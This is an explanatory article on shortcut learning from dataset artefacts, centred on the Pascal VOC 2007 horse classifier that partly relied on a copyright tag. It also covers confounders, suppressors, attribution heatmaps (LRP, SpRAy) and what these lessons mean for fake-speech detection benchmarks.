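# Shortcut learning from dataset artefacts: the Pascal VOC 2007 horse watermark and its lessons for spoofing benchmarks

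## What is a shortcut, and how does a dataset create one?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model gives the right answers on a test for a reason unrelated to the task. For instance, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on and then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, including the real world. In the best-known case, a classifier recognised horses in Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of labelled photographs, partly by a photographer's copyright tag. Researchers building fake-speech detectors later found a similar problem in their data, where the length of silence in a recording revealed whether it was genuine.

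### Why a random split does not help

A benchmark consists of examples, each with its correct answer (the label), and a way of scoring a model's answers. Its makers usually gather one large collection of examples and split it at random into two parts. Developers train the model on one part and test it on the other. The split guards against overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. It works well for this purpose because both parts come from the same source and differ only by chance.

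A random split does not expose shortcuts, because it leaves them about equally common in the training and test parts. Suppose a fifth of the horse photographs in a collection carry a tag. After a random split, about a fifth of the horse photographs in each part will carry it. The rule "tag, therefore horse" works equally well in both, and a model that uses it will tend to outscore an otherwise identical model that does not. Adding more photographs from the same sources also adds more tags. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

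In their toy example, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on test pictures from the same source, so nobody can tell from the test score which rule the network uses. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

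In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with real photographs. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures but only 20% of the cat pictures. A second version had the watermark on half the pictures of each animal, and a third had none. They trained networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve, which measure the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

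| Training pictures | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks that learned the watermark score highest on the first version of the test pictures and lowest on the other two.

### Clever Hans

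Psychologists found the same problem in a horse called Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and a commission that examined the performances in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. When asked to read a number off a card, Hans tapped it correctly 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if nobody present did. In tests with large blinders, he got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Questioners unintentionally jerked their heads very slightly upwards when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw the jerk.

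Hans's ordinary performances resembled a test set from a random split because the cue was always present. The questioner stood in view and knew the answer. Pfungst kept the questions but removed the cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses the horse's name for models that get right answers by a shortcut, calling them Clever Hans predictors.

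### Artefacts, shortcuts and confounders

*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) treats "shortcut learning", "Clever Hans effect", "confounder" and "spurious correlation" as different disciplines' names for one phenomenon. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), much machine-learning research uses "confounder" for the misleading feature itself, and it would be clearer to keep the word for its causal meaning. That seems right, because the terms would then refer to different things.

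A dataset artefact is a feature of the data that comes from how someone collected or processed it rather than from the thing to be recognised. The copyright tag is an example. Most artefacts are accidental, but an attacker can plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that works on the benchmark because of an artefact or some other incidental cue, and fails where the cue is absent or reversed. Because shortcuts belong to models rather than datasets, one model can exploit an artefact that another ignores.

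A confounder is a common cause of an input feature and the label. Here the confounder is the photographer, who puts the tag on the pictures and also chooses what to photograph, mostly horses. Neither the tag nor the horse causes the other, but the tag still carries information about whether a picture shows a horse. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of them of horses, and this photographer supplied and tagged 25, of which 20 show horses. A picture drawn at random has a 10% chance of showing a horse, but a picture with the tag has an 80% chance, so the tag helps predict the label without any information from the animal itself.

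Other causal structures produce correlations that look the same in the data. Clark and colleagues contrast the photographer with a genetic mutation that raises the risk of a disease, where the feature causes the label, and with a disease that alters an organ visible in a scan, where the label causes the feature. A model can exploit all of these correlations equally well, and ordinary training gives it no way to tell them apart, so someone who knows where the data came from has to do it.

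### Natural context and domain shift

Water appears in pictures of boats because boats float, whereas a tag appears because of how the pictures were collected. The 2024 survey calls the first kind of correlation world-induced and the second sampling-induced, meaning that it arises because the dataset is a distorted sample of the world. Its running example is a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds really do appear in front of water more often, but a photographer's signature found only on the waterbird pictures would come from the sampling. More careful collection can remove the signatures, but even a perfectly faithful sample of the world's boats would still show many boats on water.

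Whether natural context counts as the wrong cue also depends on the task. The background is a distraction if the task is to name the bird, but it is the right cue if the task is to sort pictures by habitat.

Domain shift is a difference between training and test conditions that harms a model whether or not it learned a shortcut. For example, a detector of fake speech may well get worse when it moves to a new microphone that muffles the high frequencies of every recording, genuine and fake alike, because the sound is unfamiliar. In this case the microphone is unrelated to the label. If all the genuine training recordings had come through one microphone and all the fakes through another, the microphone would be an artefact that the detector could easily use as a shortcut. The cases differ in whether the incidental feature varies with the label, which Sahidullah and colleagues also treat as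 a key consideration in their analysis.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines a similar distinction mathematically. For features *z* that do not determine the label *y*, it compares how often each occurs in training, *p*(*z*), and in testing, *q*(*z*). A feature that occurs in only one of the two, so that *p*(*z*)·*q*(*z*) = 0, contributes to what the paper calls diversity shift. A feature that occurs in both but has a different link to the label, so that *p*(*y*|*z*) ≠ *q*(*y*|*z*) for some label, contributes to correlation shift. In a standard example of correlation shift, handwritten digits are coloured red or green, and the link between colour and label is reversed between training and testing. The new microphone is closer to diversity shift. Ye and colleagues tested a range of algorithms designed for changed conditions and found that most beat ordinary training on no more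 than one of the two kinds of shift, so an algorithm that helps with unfamiliar microphones may not help with a misleading tag.

A fall in the score does not show whether a model has learned a shortcut or is affected by domain shift. The cat and dog networks trained without any watermark cannot have learned to use it, so domain shift explains why their score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs. The score of the networks that had learned the watermark fell by a similar amount, from 0.92 to 0.86, when it disappeared.

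### Suppressors

A feature that is uncorrelated with the label can also improve a model's predictions, because it correlates with the other features. It suppresses the irrelevant part of an informative feature. *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) recounts that P. Horst noticed this effect in 1941 and named such variables suppressors.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. The label *Y* is +1 or −1, and *X₂* is a nuisance quantity unrelated to it. The model receives two inputs, *X₂* and *X₁* = *Y* − *X₂*. If the label is +1 and the nuisance is 3, then *X₁* is −2, which on its own is a poor guide to the label. Adding the two inputs cancels the nuisance and recovers the label, since −2 + 3 = 1. The best linear model therefore gives *X₁* and *X₂* equal weight, although *X₂* alone carries no information about the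 label.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Similarly, a watermark that appears equally often on pictures of cats and dogs carries no information about which animal is shown, but a model may still have to detect it in order to discount it. Clark and colleagues argue that "correcting" such a model would be needless and might make it less accurate. The middle row of their results supports this, since networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on all three sets of test pictures. Showing that a model responds to a watermark is therefore not enough to show that it has learned a shortcut.

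### When a confounder does no harm

Relying on a confounder is not always a mistake. Clark and colleagues describe a hypothetical genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms from which doctors diagnose a disease and, separately, abnormalities in the patient's medical images. A model that predicts the diagnosis from the images depends entirely on this common cause. But both links are biological and stable, so they will probably hold in new patients, and the model should keep working.

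The photographer's links to the subject and the watermark are only habits. In new data, the photographer may be absent, photograph a different subject, or redesign the watermark. Clark and colleagues simulated the first two changes. Networks that relied on the watermark scored 0.86 when it was absent and 0.79 when it was present but no longer favoured dogs, so a misleading watermark did more damage than a missing one.

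Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example of an unstable link. A classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital alone predicted it reasonably well. The model performed surprisingly poorly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. The hospital is the confounder here, and its link to pneumonia might have held for some time if nobody had used the model elsewhere. How much a shortcut matters therefore depends on where people intend to use the model, which a benchmark score does not record.

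### Average precision, anti-spoofing and equal error rate

Researchers score the horse case and the speech case differently. For the horses they use average precision (AP), which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of one class above all the others. They sort the pictures by score and, at each true horse, note what share of the pictures so far are horses. In its simplest form, AP is the mean of those shares. With horses in places 1, 2 and 4 and a cow in place 3, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and AP is about 92%. If the last horse carries a tag that raises its score above the cow's, AP rises to 100%.

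Anti-spoofing means distinguishing genuine human speech or faces (bona fide) from synthetic, converted or replayed ones (spoofed). The detector is called a countermeasure. A bank's call centre might use one to stop a caller using an imitation of a customer's voice.

A countermeasure gives each recording a score and accepts it as bona fide (genuine) if the score is above a chosen threshold. With ten genuine recordings and ten spoofed ones, a strict threshold might reject four genuine recordings and accept one fake, while a lax one might reject one genuine recording and accept four fakes. A threshold between these rejects two genuine recordings and accepts two fakes. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are then both 20%, which is the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better, and guessing gives 50%. Like AP, the EER depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so a countermeasure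 that ranks recordings by an artefact can achieve the same EER as one that ranks them by real traces of synthesis.

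## What did the horse classifier learn from Pascal VOC 2007?

The horse classifier learned to treat a copyright tag as a sign of a horse, but it also used hurdles, riders and other things in the photographs. The tag appears on only about a fifth of the horse photographs, too few to account for most of the classifier's score. The two papers that report the case show the tag's effect on individual edited pictures, but neither gives a score for the whole test set without the tag.

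### The photographs

Pascal VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs from Flickr, with labels for 20 kinds of object such as horses, sheep, boats, cars and people. One photograph can show several of them. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues built the collection for a yearly competition in object recognition, as they describe in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*. They searched Flickr with lists of keywords, downloaded 500,000 of the results at random and removed near-duplicates. Annotators then went through a random selection of these and discarded photographs that showed none of the 20 objects. The organisers gave competitors 5,011 labelled photographs for training, 287 of which showed horses. They tested the entries on the remaining 4,952, 274 of which showed horses.

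The organisers were wary of bias, and used pictures that no researcher had chosen and that had not been taken with object recognition in mind. They noticed that the collection held too many Christmas trees, because they had searched in January and Flickr returned the newest pictures first, but they missed the copyright tags. Annotators recorded each object's class, position, orientation and whether part of it was hidden, but the labels had no field for text on the picture. The search words may also have favoured riding events, since the list for horses included "jump", "dressage", "steeplechase" and "equestrian".

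Everingham and colleagues also tried to work out what the classifiers had learned by looking at the photographs that five of the entries ranked highest. Among the photographs with no bicycle, the top five for "bicycle" all showed birds on branches, perhaps because thin branches resemble tubes and spokes. Among those with no chair, the top photographs for "chair" showed rooms where one would expect chairs. Looking at mistakes like these can expose a misleading cue, but it works less well when the cue produces right answers, because a tagged horse near the top of the ranking looks like a success. The paper's examples cover cars, cats, bicycles, chairs and people, but not horses.

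### The two classifiers

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared an older kind of image classifier with a deep neural network on these photographs. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran more tests on the same two classifiers and gave fuller technical details.

The older model is a Fisher vector classifier. It turns a photograph into a long list of numbers and then applies a simple weighted sum:

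1. The software shrinks the photograph until its longer side is at most 480 pixels and converts it to grey. It then describes many small, overlapping patches by the directions of the edges in them. Each description, called a local descriptor, starts with 128 numbers, which the software compresses to 80.
2. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to the descriptors from the training photographs. This model consists of 256 bell-shaped clusters, each standing for a common kind of patch.
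3. For a new photograph, it measures how the patches differ from what the clusters predict. The result is the Fisher vector.
4. It repeats the third step for eight areas of the photograph (the whole, three strips and four quarters) and joins the eight results end to end.
5. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. If the total is high enough, the answer is "horse".

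The third step uses three kinds of measurement. Take one cluster and one of the 80 descriptor values. Let *s* be the cluster's overall share of the patches, *μ* its mean and *σ* its standard deviation. Let *l* be a patch's value, and *γ* the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the patch belongs to the cluster. The patch then contributes

- (*γ* − *s*)/√*s*, which shows whether this kind of patch is unusually common,
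- *γ*(*l* − *μ*)/(*σ*√*s*), which shows how far such patches lie from the cluster's centre, and
- *γ*[(*l* − *μ*)²/*σ*² − 1]/√(2*s*), which shows whether they are unusually spread out.

For example, suppose the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and a patch has the value 14. The patch is two standard deviations above the mean, so (*l* − *μ*)/*σ* is 2 and the term in square brackets is 3. The software averages each measurement over all the patches in an area. Patches typical of the training photographs give averages near zero, so the Fisher vector mostly reflects what is unusual about a picture.

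Each cluster supplies one number of the first kind and 80 of each of the other two, or 161 in all. With 256 clusters and eight areas, each photograph is described by 329,728 numbers. The classifier has a separate weight for each number, so the small, sharp edges of lettering can raise the horse score when they appear in the bottom-left quarter and have no effect on it elsewhere.

The deep network had already learned to classify images from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers gave it a new output layer for the 20 Pascal classes and trained it further on photographs from the 2012 edition of Pascal VOC, using ten crops of each. The two models differed in their design, their earlier training and the Pascal photographs they learned from. Comparing them can show that one used the tag and the other did not, but it cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

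### The scores

Both models answer a separate yes-or-no question for each of the 20 classes. These are some of their average precision (AP) scores on the 2007 test photographs:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

(The 2016 paper prints the first mean as 55.99, but the 20 class scores average 59.99, the figure in the 2019 paper.)

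The deep network far outperformed the Fisher vector classifier on most animals. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the gap for sheep with attribution heatmaps, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model to the pixels. In two example pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the wool's texture and some of the surrounding grass, while a human face counted against "sheep". The deep network's heatmaps followed the animal's outline.

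Horses were an exception, with a gap of barely one percentage point. The Fisher vector classifier even beat the 2007 competition's best horse score of 77.5%. From the scores alone, this older method seems good at recognising horses.

### The evidence for the tag

The first hint came from the heatmaps for one horse photograph. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted almost only the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. The corner also stood out when they averaged the heatmaps over a random sample of horse photographs. The pattern was therefore not limited to one picture, though a minority of strong cases could have dominated the average.

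Lapuschkin and colleagues then found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse photographs, in both the training and test sets. They do not say how many photographs of other things carry a tag. They trace the tagged photographs to a single horse-themed website. The tag seems to have had more than one version, since ViRelAy's *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to software for browsing heatmaps, describes several groups of horse photographs, each with its own copyright notice.

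A heatmap and a correlation are not enough to show that the classifier used the tag, especially since Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlight watermarks even when a model has not learned to rely on them. Editing the pictures gives separate evidence. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a photograph that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled "horse". The classifier no longer detected the horse, although it was still in the picture. In the heatmap, the strong scores around the tag disappeared and the rest stayed the same.

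They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly found no horse, but when they added the tag, it reported one. This is the most striking result in the paper because the picture contains no horse, so the tag must have tipped the decision. But it is only one picture, and the meadow may have helped. If green fields already count somewhat in favour of "horse", the tag needed to add less than it would have on a city street.

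Removing the tag from the horse photograph hardly changed the deep network's output or heatmap. This result is also a check on the editing, since an edit that spoiled the picture might have affected both models.

Together, these tests show that the tag could change the Fisher vector classifier's answer. They do not show how often it did, because the papers illustrate the edits with individual pictures and do not report how many answers changed.

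### Counts over the whole test set

Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the test set's horse photographs into those with the tag and those without, and compared each group with all the test photographs that showed no horse. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the deep network did about equally well on both.

This result covers the whole test set, but nobody edited the photographs, so the tagged and untagged ones may differ in other ways. The tagged photographs come from one horse-themed website and may include more of the riding scenes that the Fisher vector classifier classifies easily. The deep network performed similarly on both groups, but that does not rule out this explanation, because it relied much less on such surroundings.

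The researchers met the same difficulty with hurdles at riding events. Both models detected horses better when a hurdle was present, but the heatmaps suggested that only the Fisher vector classifier used hurdles as a cue. Its heatmaps highlighted the hurdles themselves, while the deep network's highlighted the horse and rider. The deep network may have done better on these photographs because they often show a horse in mid-jump from the front.

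Another measure suggests that the classifier did not rely on the tag alone. Using the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive heatmap score outside the box by the average inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings scored higher than the object. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's ratio was 0.40, against 0.28 for the deep network. Seven of the other 19 classes had higher ratios, so the horse class does not stand out on this measure. If the tag is small and missing from most of the pictures, averaging would dilute its effect, which could explain this result.

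Grouping the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps by similarity produced four groups, which fit this reading. Two were of tags, one on upright pictures and one on wide ones. The other two were unrelated to the tag, with one showing horses with riders and the other showing hurdles and other riding surroundings.

### How high a score could the tag earn?

The obvious way to measure the tag's importance is to edit it out of every test photograph and recompute the AP. Neither paper reports such a score, though it would take fewer than a hundred edits. The published counts do allow a rough calculation of how well a classifier could do with the tag alone.

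The 2007 competition computed AP from 11 levels of recall, the share of all horses found so far: 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. At each level, the rule takes the precision, which is the share of photographs so far that really show horses. More exactly, it takes the best precision *p* at that recall *r* or any higher one, so that small wiggles in the ranking do not matter:

AP = (1/11) Σ max *p*(*r*′), taken over *r*′ ≥ *r*, for *r* = 0, 0.1, …, 1.

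Suppose 55 of the 274 test photographs of horses (20%) carry the tag, and no other photograph does. A classifier that uses only the tag ranks these 55 first and the other 4,897 photographs at random. The remaining 219 photographs of horses are then spread evenly among those 4,897, on average about one in every 22.

| Recall level | Horses found | Photographs ranked so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
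| 0%, 10% and 20% | up to 55 | up to 55 | 100% |
| 30% | 83 | 681 | 12.2% |
| 40% | 110 | 1,285 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 137 | 1,889 | 7.3% |
| 60% | 165 | 2,515 | 6.6% |
| 70% | 192 | 3,118 | 6.2% |
| 80% | 220 | 3,745 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 247 | 4,348 | 5.7% |
| 100% | 274 | 4,952 | 5.5% |

The first three levels contribute 100% each and the other eight add up to 58%, so the AP is 358/11, or about 33%. Ranking all the photographs at random would give around 6%. The tag is therefore a valuable cue, but ranking by it gives an AP far below the classifier's actual score of 80.45%.

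The calculation assumes that only horse photographs carry the tag, which if anything overstates the tag's AP. The result also depends somewhat on the exact share of horses with the tag. If the share were 18% instead of 20%, the AP would fall to about 26%, because the classifier would run out of tagged horses before reaching 20% recall. The simpler form of AP, which averages the precision at each horse, gives about 27% for the original example. None of these changes brings the tag's AP close to 80%.

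The gap also shows how much of the classifier's score must have come from cues other than the tag. Even with perfect precision at the first three recall levels, the classifier needed precision averaging about 73% at the other eight to reach 80.45%, and the tag alone gives about 7% there. Everingham and colleagues note that this scoring penalises a method that finds only some of the examples, such as cars seen from the side, however precisely it finds them. It would also penalise a classifier that recognised only tagged horses.

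The classifier must also have ranked most of the untagged horses well. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that many of these photographs came from riding competitions, and that the heatmaps marked hurdles and other obstacles as decisive. The hurdles, riding scenes, horses and riders therefore probably account for much of the remaining score. How much each contributed is unknown, because nobody has tested the classifier with the hurdles edited out.

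Some of the wording in the 2019 paper therefore looks too strong. It describes the classifier as relying mainly on the tag and as likely to miss horses in the real world. The first claim fits the tagged photographs, but about four-fifths of the horses had no tag, and the classifier must have found most of them in some other way. The second claim is plausible for a horse in an unusual setting, but the classifier might do quite well on a horse jumping a fence at a show.

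The calculation also doesn't show that the tag was unimportant. The AP a classifier could reach using the tag alone differs from the AP it would lose without the tag. In the worst case, editing out the tags would send all 55 tagged horses to the bottom of the ranking. AP could then be no higher than about 74%, even if the classifier ranked every other horse perfectly. If riders and hurdles kept the tagged horses fairly high in the ranking, AP might fall by only a few points. The single edited photograph doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

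### Boats and water

The Fisher vector classifier used context more extensively for boats. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that in almost all the boat photographs, its heatmaps mostly highlighted the water below the boat. When a boat blocked part of the water, the heatmap often gave the boat a negative score, which means it counted as evidence against a boat being present. People on deck also counted as evidence against a boat, although people and boats often appear together in the collection.

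The ratio of scores outside the annotators' boxes to scores inside them supports this. For boats, the Fisher vector classifier's ratio was 1.08, the highest of all 20 classes and the only one above 1. The deep network's ratio for boats was 0.28, and its heatmaps followed the boats and their sails.

The researchers also gave both models a picture of a shipwreck on land. The deep network's heatmap still showed evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap showed strong evidence against a boat, and the classifier labelled the picture "aeroplane". Its heatmaps for aeroplanes often highlighted open sky at the top of the picture, which may explain the label. In 2016, Lapuschkin and colleagues had predicted that the classifier's performance would probably drop drastically on boats out of water. The shipwreck result fits that prediction, but a proper test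 would need many such pictures.

A classifier that relies on water will do well on most photographs of boats, because boats usually float on water, though it will fail in a dry dock. The way the organisers built the collection may have made water a better clue than it is in ordinary life. They searched for boats with words such as "beach", "river" and "lake", but their annotators discarded any photograph that showed none of the 20 kinds of object. This excluded pictures of empty lakes, so a classifier had fewer chances to learn that water often appears without a boat.

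The boat example arguably reveals a deeper problem with the Fisher vector classifier than the horse example. The copyright tag affected about a fifth of the horse class, whereas the classifier relied on water across nearly the whole boat class. The horse example probably became famous because the error is so easy to see, since a copyright notice is clearly not part of what makes an animal a horse.

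### Two misquotations

Later papers have sometimes got the details wrong. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) cite the case to introduce their finding that the length of silence gives away the labels in fake-speech data. They write that "all images of horses also contained a specific watermark", but only about 20% did. If all 274 test photographs of horses had carried the watermark and no others had, a classifier could have scored 100% by looking for the watermark alone. The real case is a more useful warning for fake-speech detection, because it shows that a model can learn a cue that is missing from most examples of a class.

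Clark and colleagues refer to a "horse vs. car classification task", but the horse detector had to distinguish photographs with horses from all the others, including those of dogs, sofas and trains. The car comes from the picture in which the researchers inserted the tag. The mistake does not affect Clark and colleagues' own experiments, but it changes how useful the tag would be. A test with only the 274 horse photographs and the 721 car photographs would contain far fewer photographs without horses. By the same calculation as before, and ignoring any photographs that show both, the tag alone would then give an AP of about 51% instead of 33%.

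## Can attribution heatmaps reveal a shortcut?

A heatmap led researchers to the copyright tag, so heatmaps can help people find a shortcut, but they are much weaker as proof of one. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted a watermark almost as strongly when it carried no information about the label as when it predicted the label. A bright patch on a heatmap is a good reason to edit some pictures and see whether the model's answers change. A heatmap with no suspicious patch is only weak evidence that there is no shortcut, because some cues have no particular location and others may be missing from the pictures people inspect.

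### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

LRP takes a model's output score and shares it out among the pixels. A pixel's share is its relevance. Positive relevance counts towards the answer and negative relevance counts against it. The central principle is conservation, which means that the shares must add up to the score:

Σ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's score for picture *x*, and *R*ₚ is the relevance of pixel *p*.

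A neural network passes a picture through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the products. LRP goes back through the same layers from the output. If neuron *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, each of its inputs receives a share in proportion to its contribution *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ, the input's value times its weight. An input that feeds several neurons collects a share from each:

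*R*ᵢ = Σ *R*ⱼ · *z*ᵢⱼ / (*z*ⱼ + *ε* · sign(*z*ⱼ)), summed over the neurons *j* that input *i* feeds.

The total of the contributions to neuron *j* is *z*ⱼ, and *ε* is a positive number that keeps the divisor away from zero.

For example, suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −2. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, which add up to 4. If the neuron's relevance is also 4 and *ε* = 0, the first input receives 6/4 × 4 = 6 and the second receives −2/4 × 4 = −2. These shares add up to 4, so relevance is conserved.

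The stabilising term *ε* matters when the contributions nearly cancel. If they were 6 and −5.9, their total would be only 0.1, and the same relevance of 4 would be split into shares of 240 and −236. Setting *ε* to 1 reduces these to about 21.8 and −21.5, but the shares then add up to about 0.4 instead of 4, so conservation no longer holds exactly.

Another version, the αβ-rule, divides up the positive and negative contributions separately:

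*R*ᵢ = Σ *R*ⱼ · (*α* · *z*ᵢⱼ⁺/*z*ⱼ⁺ − *β* · *z*ᵢⱼ⁻/*z*ⱼ⁻), with *α* − *β* = 1.

The plus and minus signs mark sums that include only the positive or only the negative contributions. The choice of rule changes the result for the original neuron considerably:

| Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, *ε* = 0 | 6 | −2 |
| ε-rule, *ε* = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 |
| αβ-rule, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 | 8 | −4 |
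| αβ-rule, *α* = 1, *β* = 0 | 4 | 0 |

LRP is therefore a family of rules rather than a single method, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that researchers should justify the rule they choose for each layer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had to adapt LRP to the Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network. They started with how much each number in the Fisher vector contributed to the final weighted sum, then used the ε-rule to pass this relevance back to the patches of the photograph. They spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so the heatmaps can show that a corner matters, but not which letters in it. For the deep network, the 2019 tests used the αβ-rule with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, so the two models' heatmaps were computed differently.

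The researchers also checked that the Fisher vector heatmaps were related to the classifier's behaviour. They replaced parts of a picture with random patches, and the score fell faster when they started with the most relevant parts than when they went in random order. This is useful evidence, but random order is a weak baseline, and replacing the parts with the strongest edges first might also have beaten it.

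Relevance also depends on what zero stands for. In the two-input neuron, the first input's relevance of 6 is the amount by which the total would fall if that input were zero. In an ordinary digital picture, zero means black. A black pixel contributes nothing to the first layer, so the ε-rule gives it no relevance, even if the network's output depends on that pixel being black. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with a network that played a video game on a black background, and they switched to a different rule for the first layer.

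### The outside-to-inside ratio

The ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to compare average positive relevance outside and inside the annotators' boxes has this formula:

*μ* = [(1/|*P*ₒᵤₜ|) Σ *R*_q] / [(1/|*P*ᵢₙ|) Σ *R*ₚ]

The top sum is over the pixels outside the boxes (*P*ₒᵤₜ), the bottom sum is over those inside (*P*ᵢₙ), and the vertical bars denote the number of pixels in each set.

The Fisher vector classifier's high ratio for boats reflects the water, which fills much of the background in nearly every boat picture. A small tag can have little effect on the class average. For example, if the box covers half of a horse picture and the background normally scores 0.3 times as much per pixel as the inside of the box, the ratio is 0.30. A background tag that covers 1% of the picture and scores ten times as much per pixel as the inside of the box raises that picture's ratio to about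 0.49. But if only a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag, the class average rises to just 0.34, which would give a reader no reason to suspect a copyright notice.

The boxes can also make the ratio misleading. An aeroplane photographed at an angle during take-off leaves a lot of sky inside its box, and this sky counts as part of the aeroplane. The deep network's ratio for aeroplanes was 0.09, the lowest of all 20 classes, so by this measure it relied least on the surroundings for that class. However, a later analysis found that the network had learned a shortcut for aeroplanes.

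### Sorting heatmaps by similarity

That analysis was spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019 because nobody could inspect thousands of heatmaps by hand. It looks for groups of pictures with similar heatmaps:

1. The software computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. It shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 squares by adding up the relevance in each square. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
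3. It links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. The number of links grows with the logarithm of the number of pictures, which gives five or six for the 274 test photographs of horses.
4. It turns the network of links into a matrix and calculates the matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that show how many separate groups there are.
5. A person looks at the groups and works out what the pictures in each have in common.

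The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. The entries of *W* are 1 for heatmaps that have a link and 0 for those that don't, and *D* lists how many links each heatmap has. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. For example, take four heatmaps that form two linked pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. A single link between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one group remains in the strict sense, but the second eigenvalue is still fairly small, and the jump after it suggests two loosely connected groups. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the researchers looked for such jumps, called eigengaps. (They used a rescaled version of *L* so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

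The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth, which gave the four groups described earlier. Lapuschkin and colleagues call these four strategies, but the two tag groups look like one. The tag may simply land in a different part of the grid when the picture has a different shape.

The deep network's heatmaps for horses formed one large group, and so did the photographs themselves. Applying SpRAy to the Fisher vector heatmaps therefore revealed something that a similar analysis of the photographs had not. The researchers did not report grouping the outputs of a simple edge detector, which would have been a fairer comparison because shrinking a whole photograph may blur away its lettering.

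SpRAy also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate cue. A group of heatmaps that all highlight horses' heads would look just as distinct as a group that highlights tags, so a person has to recognise which cue is legitimate. A heatmap doesn't always show which feature of a highlighted area matters, either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a refinement called conditional relevance propagation, which sends relevance only through selected channels of the network. This can separate the contributions of different learned features to the same answer.

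### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy's most impressive result concerns the deep network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers shrank each photograph and filled the empty space by repeating the pixels along its edges. For a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this adds plain strips of sky above and below.

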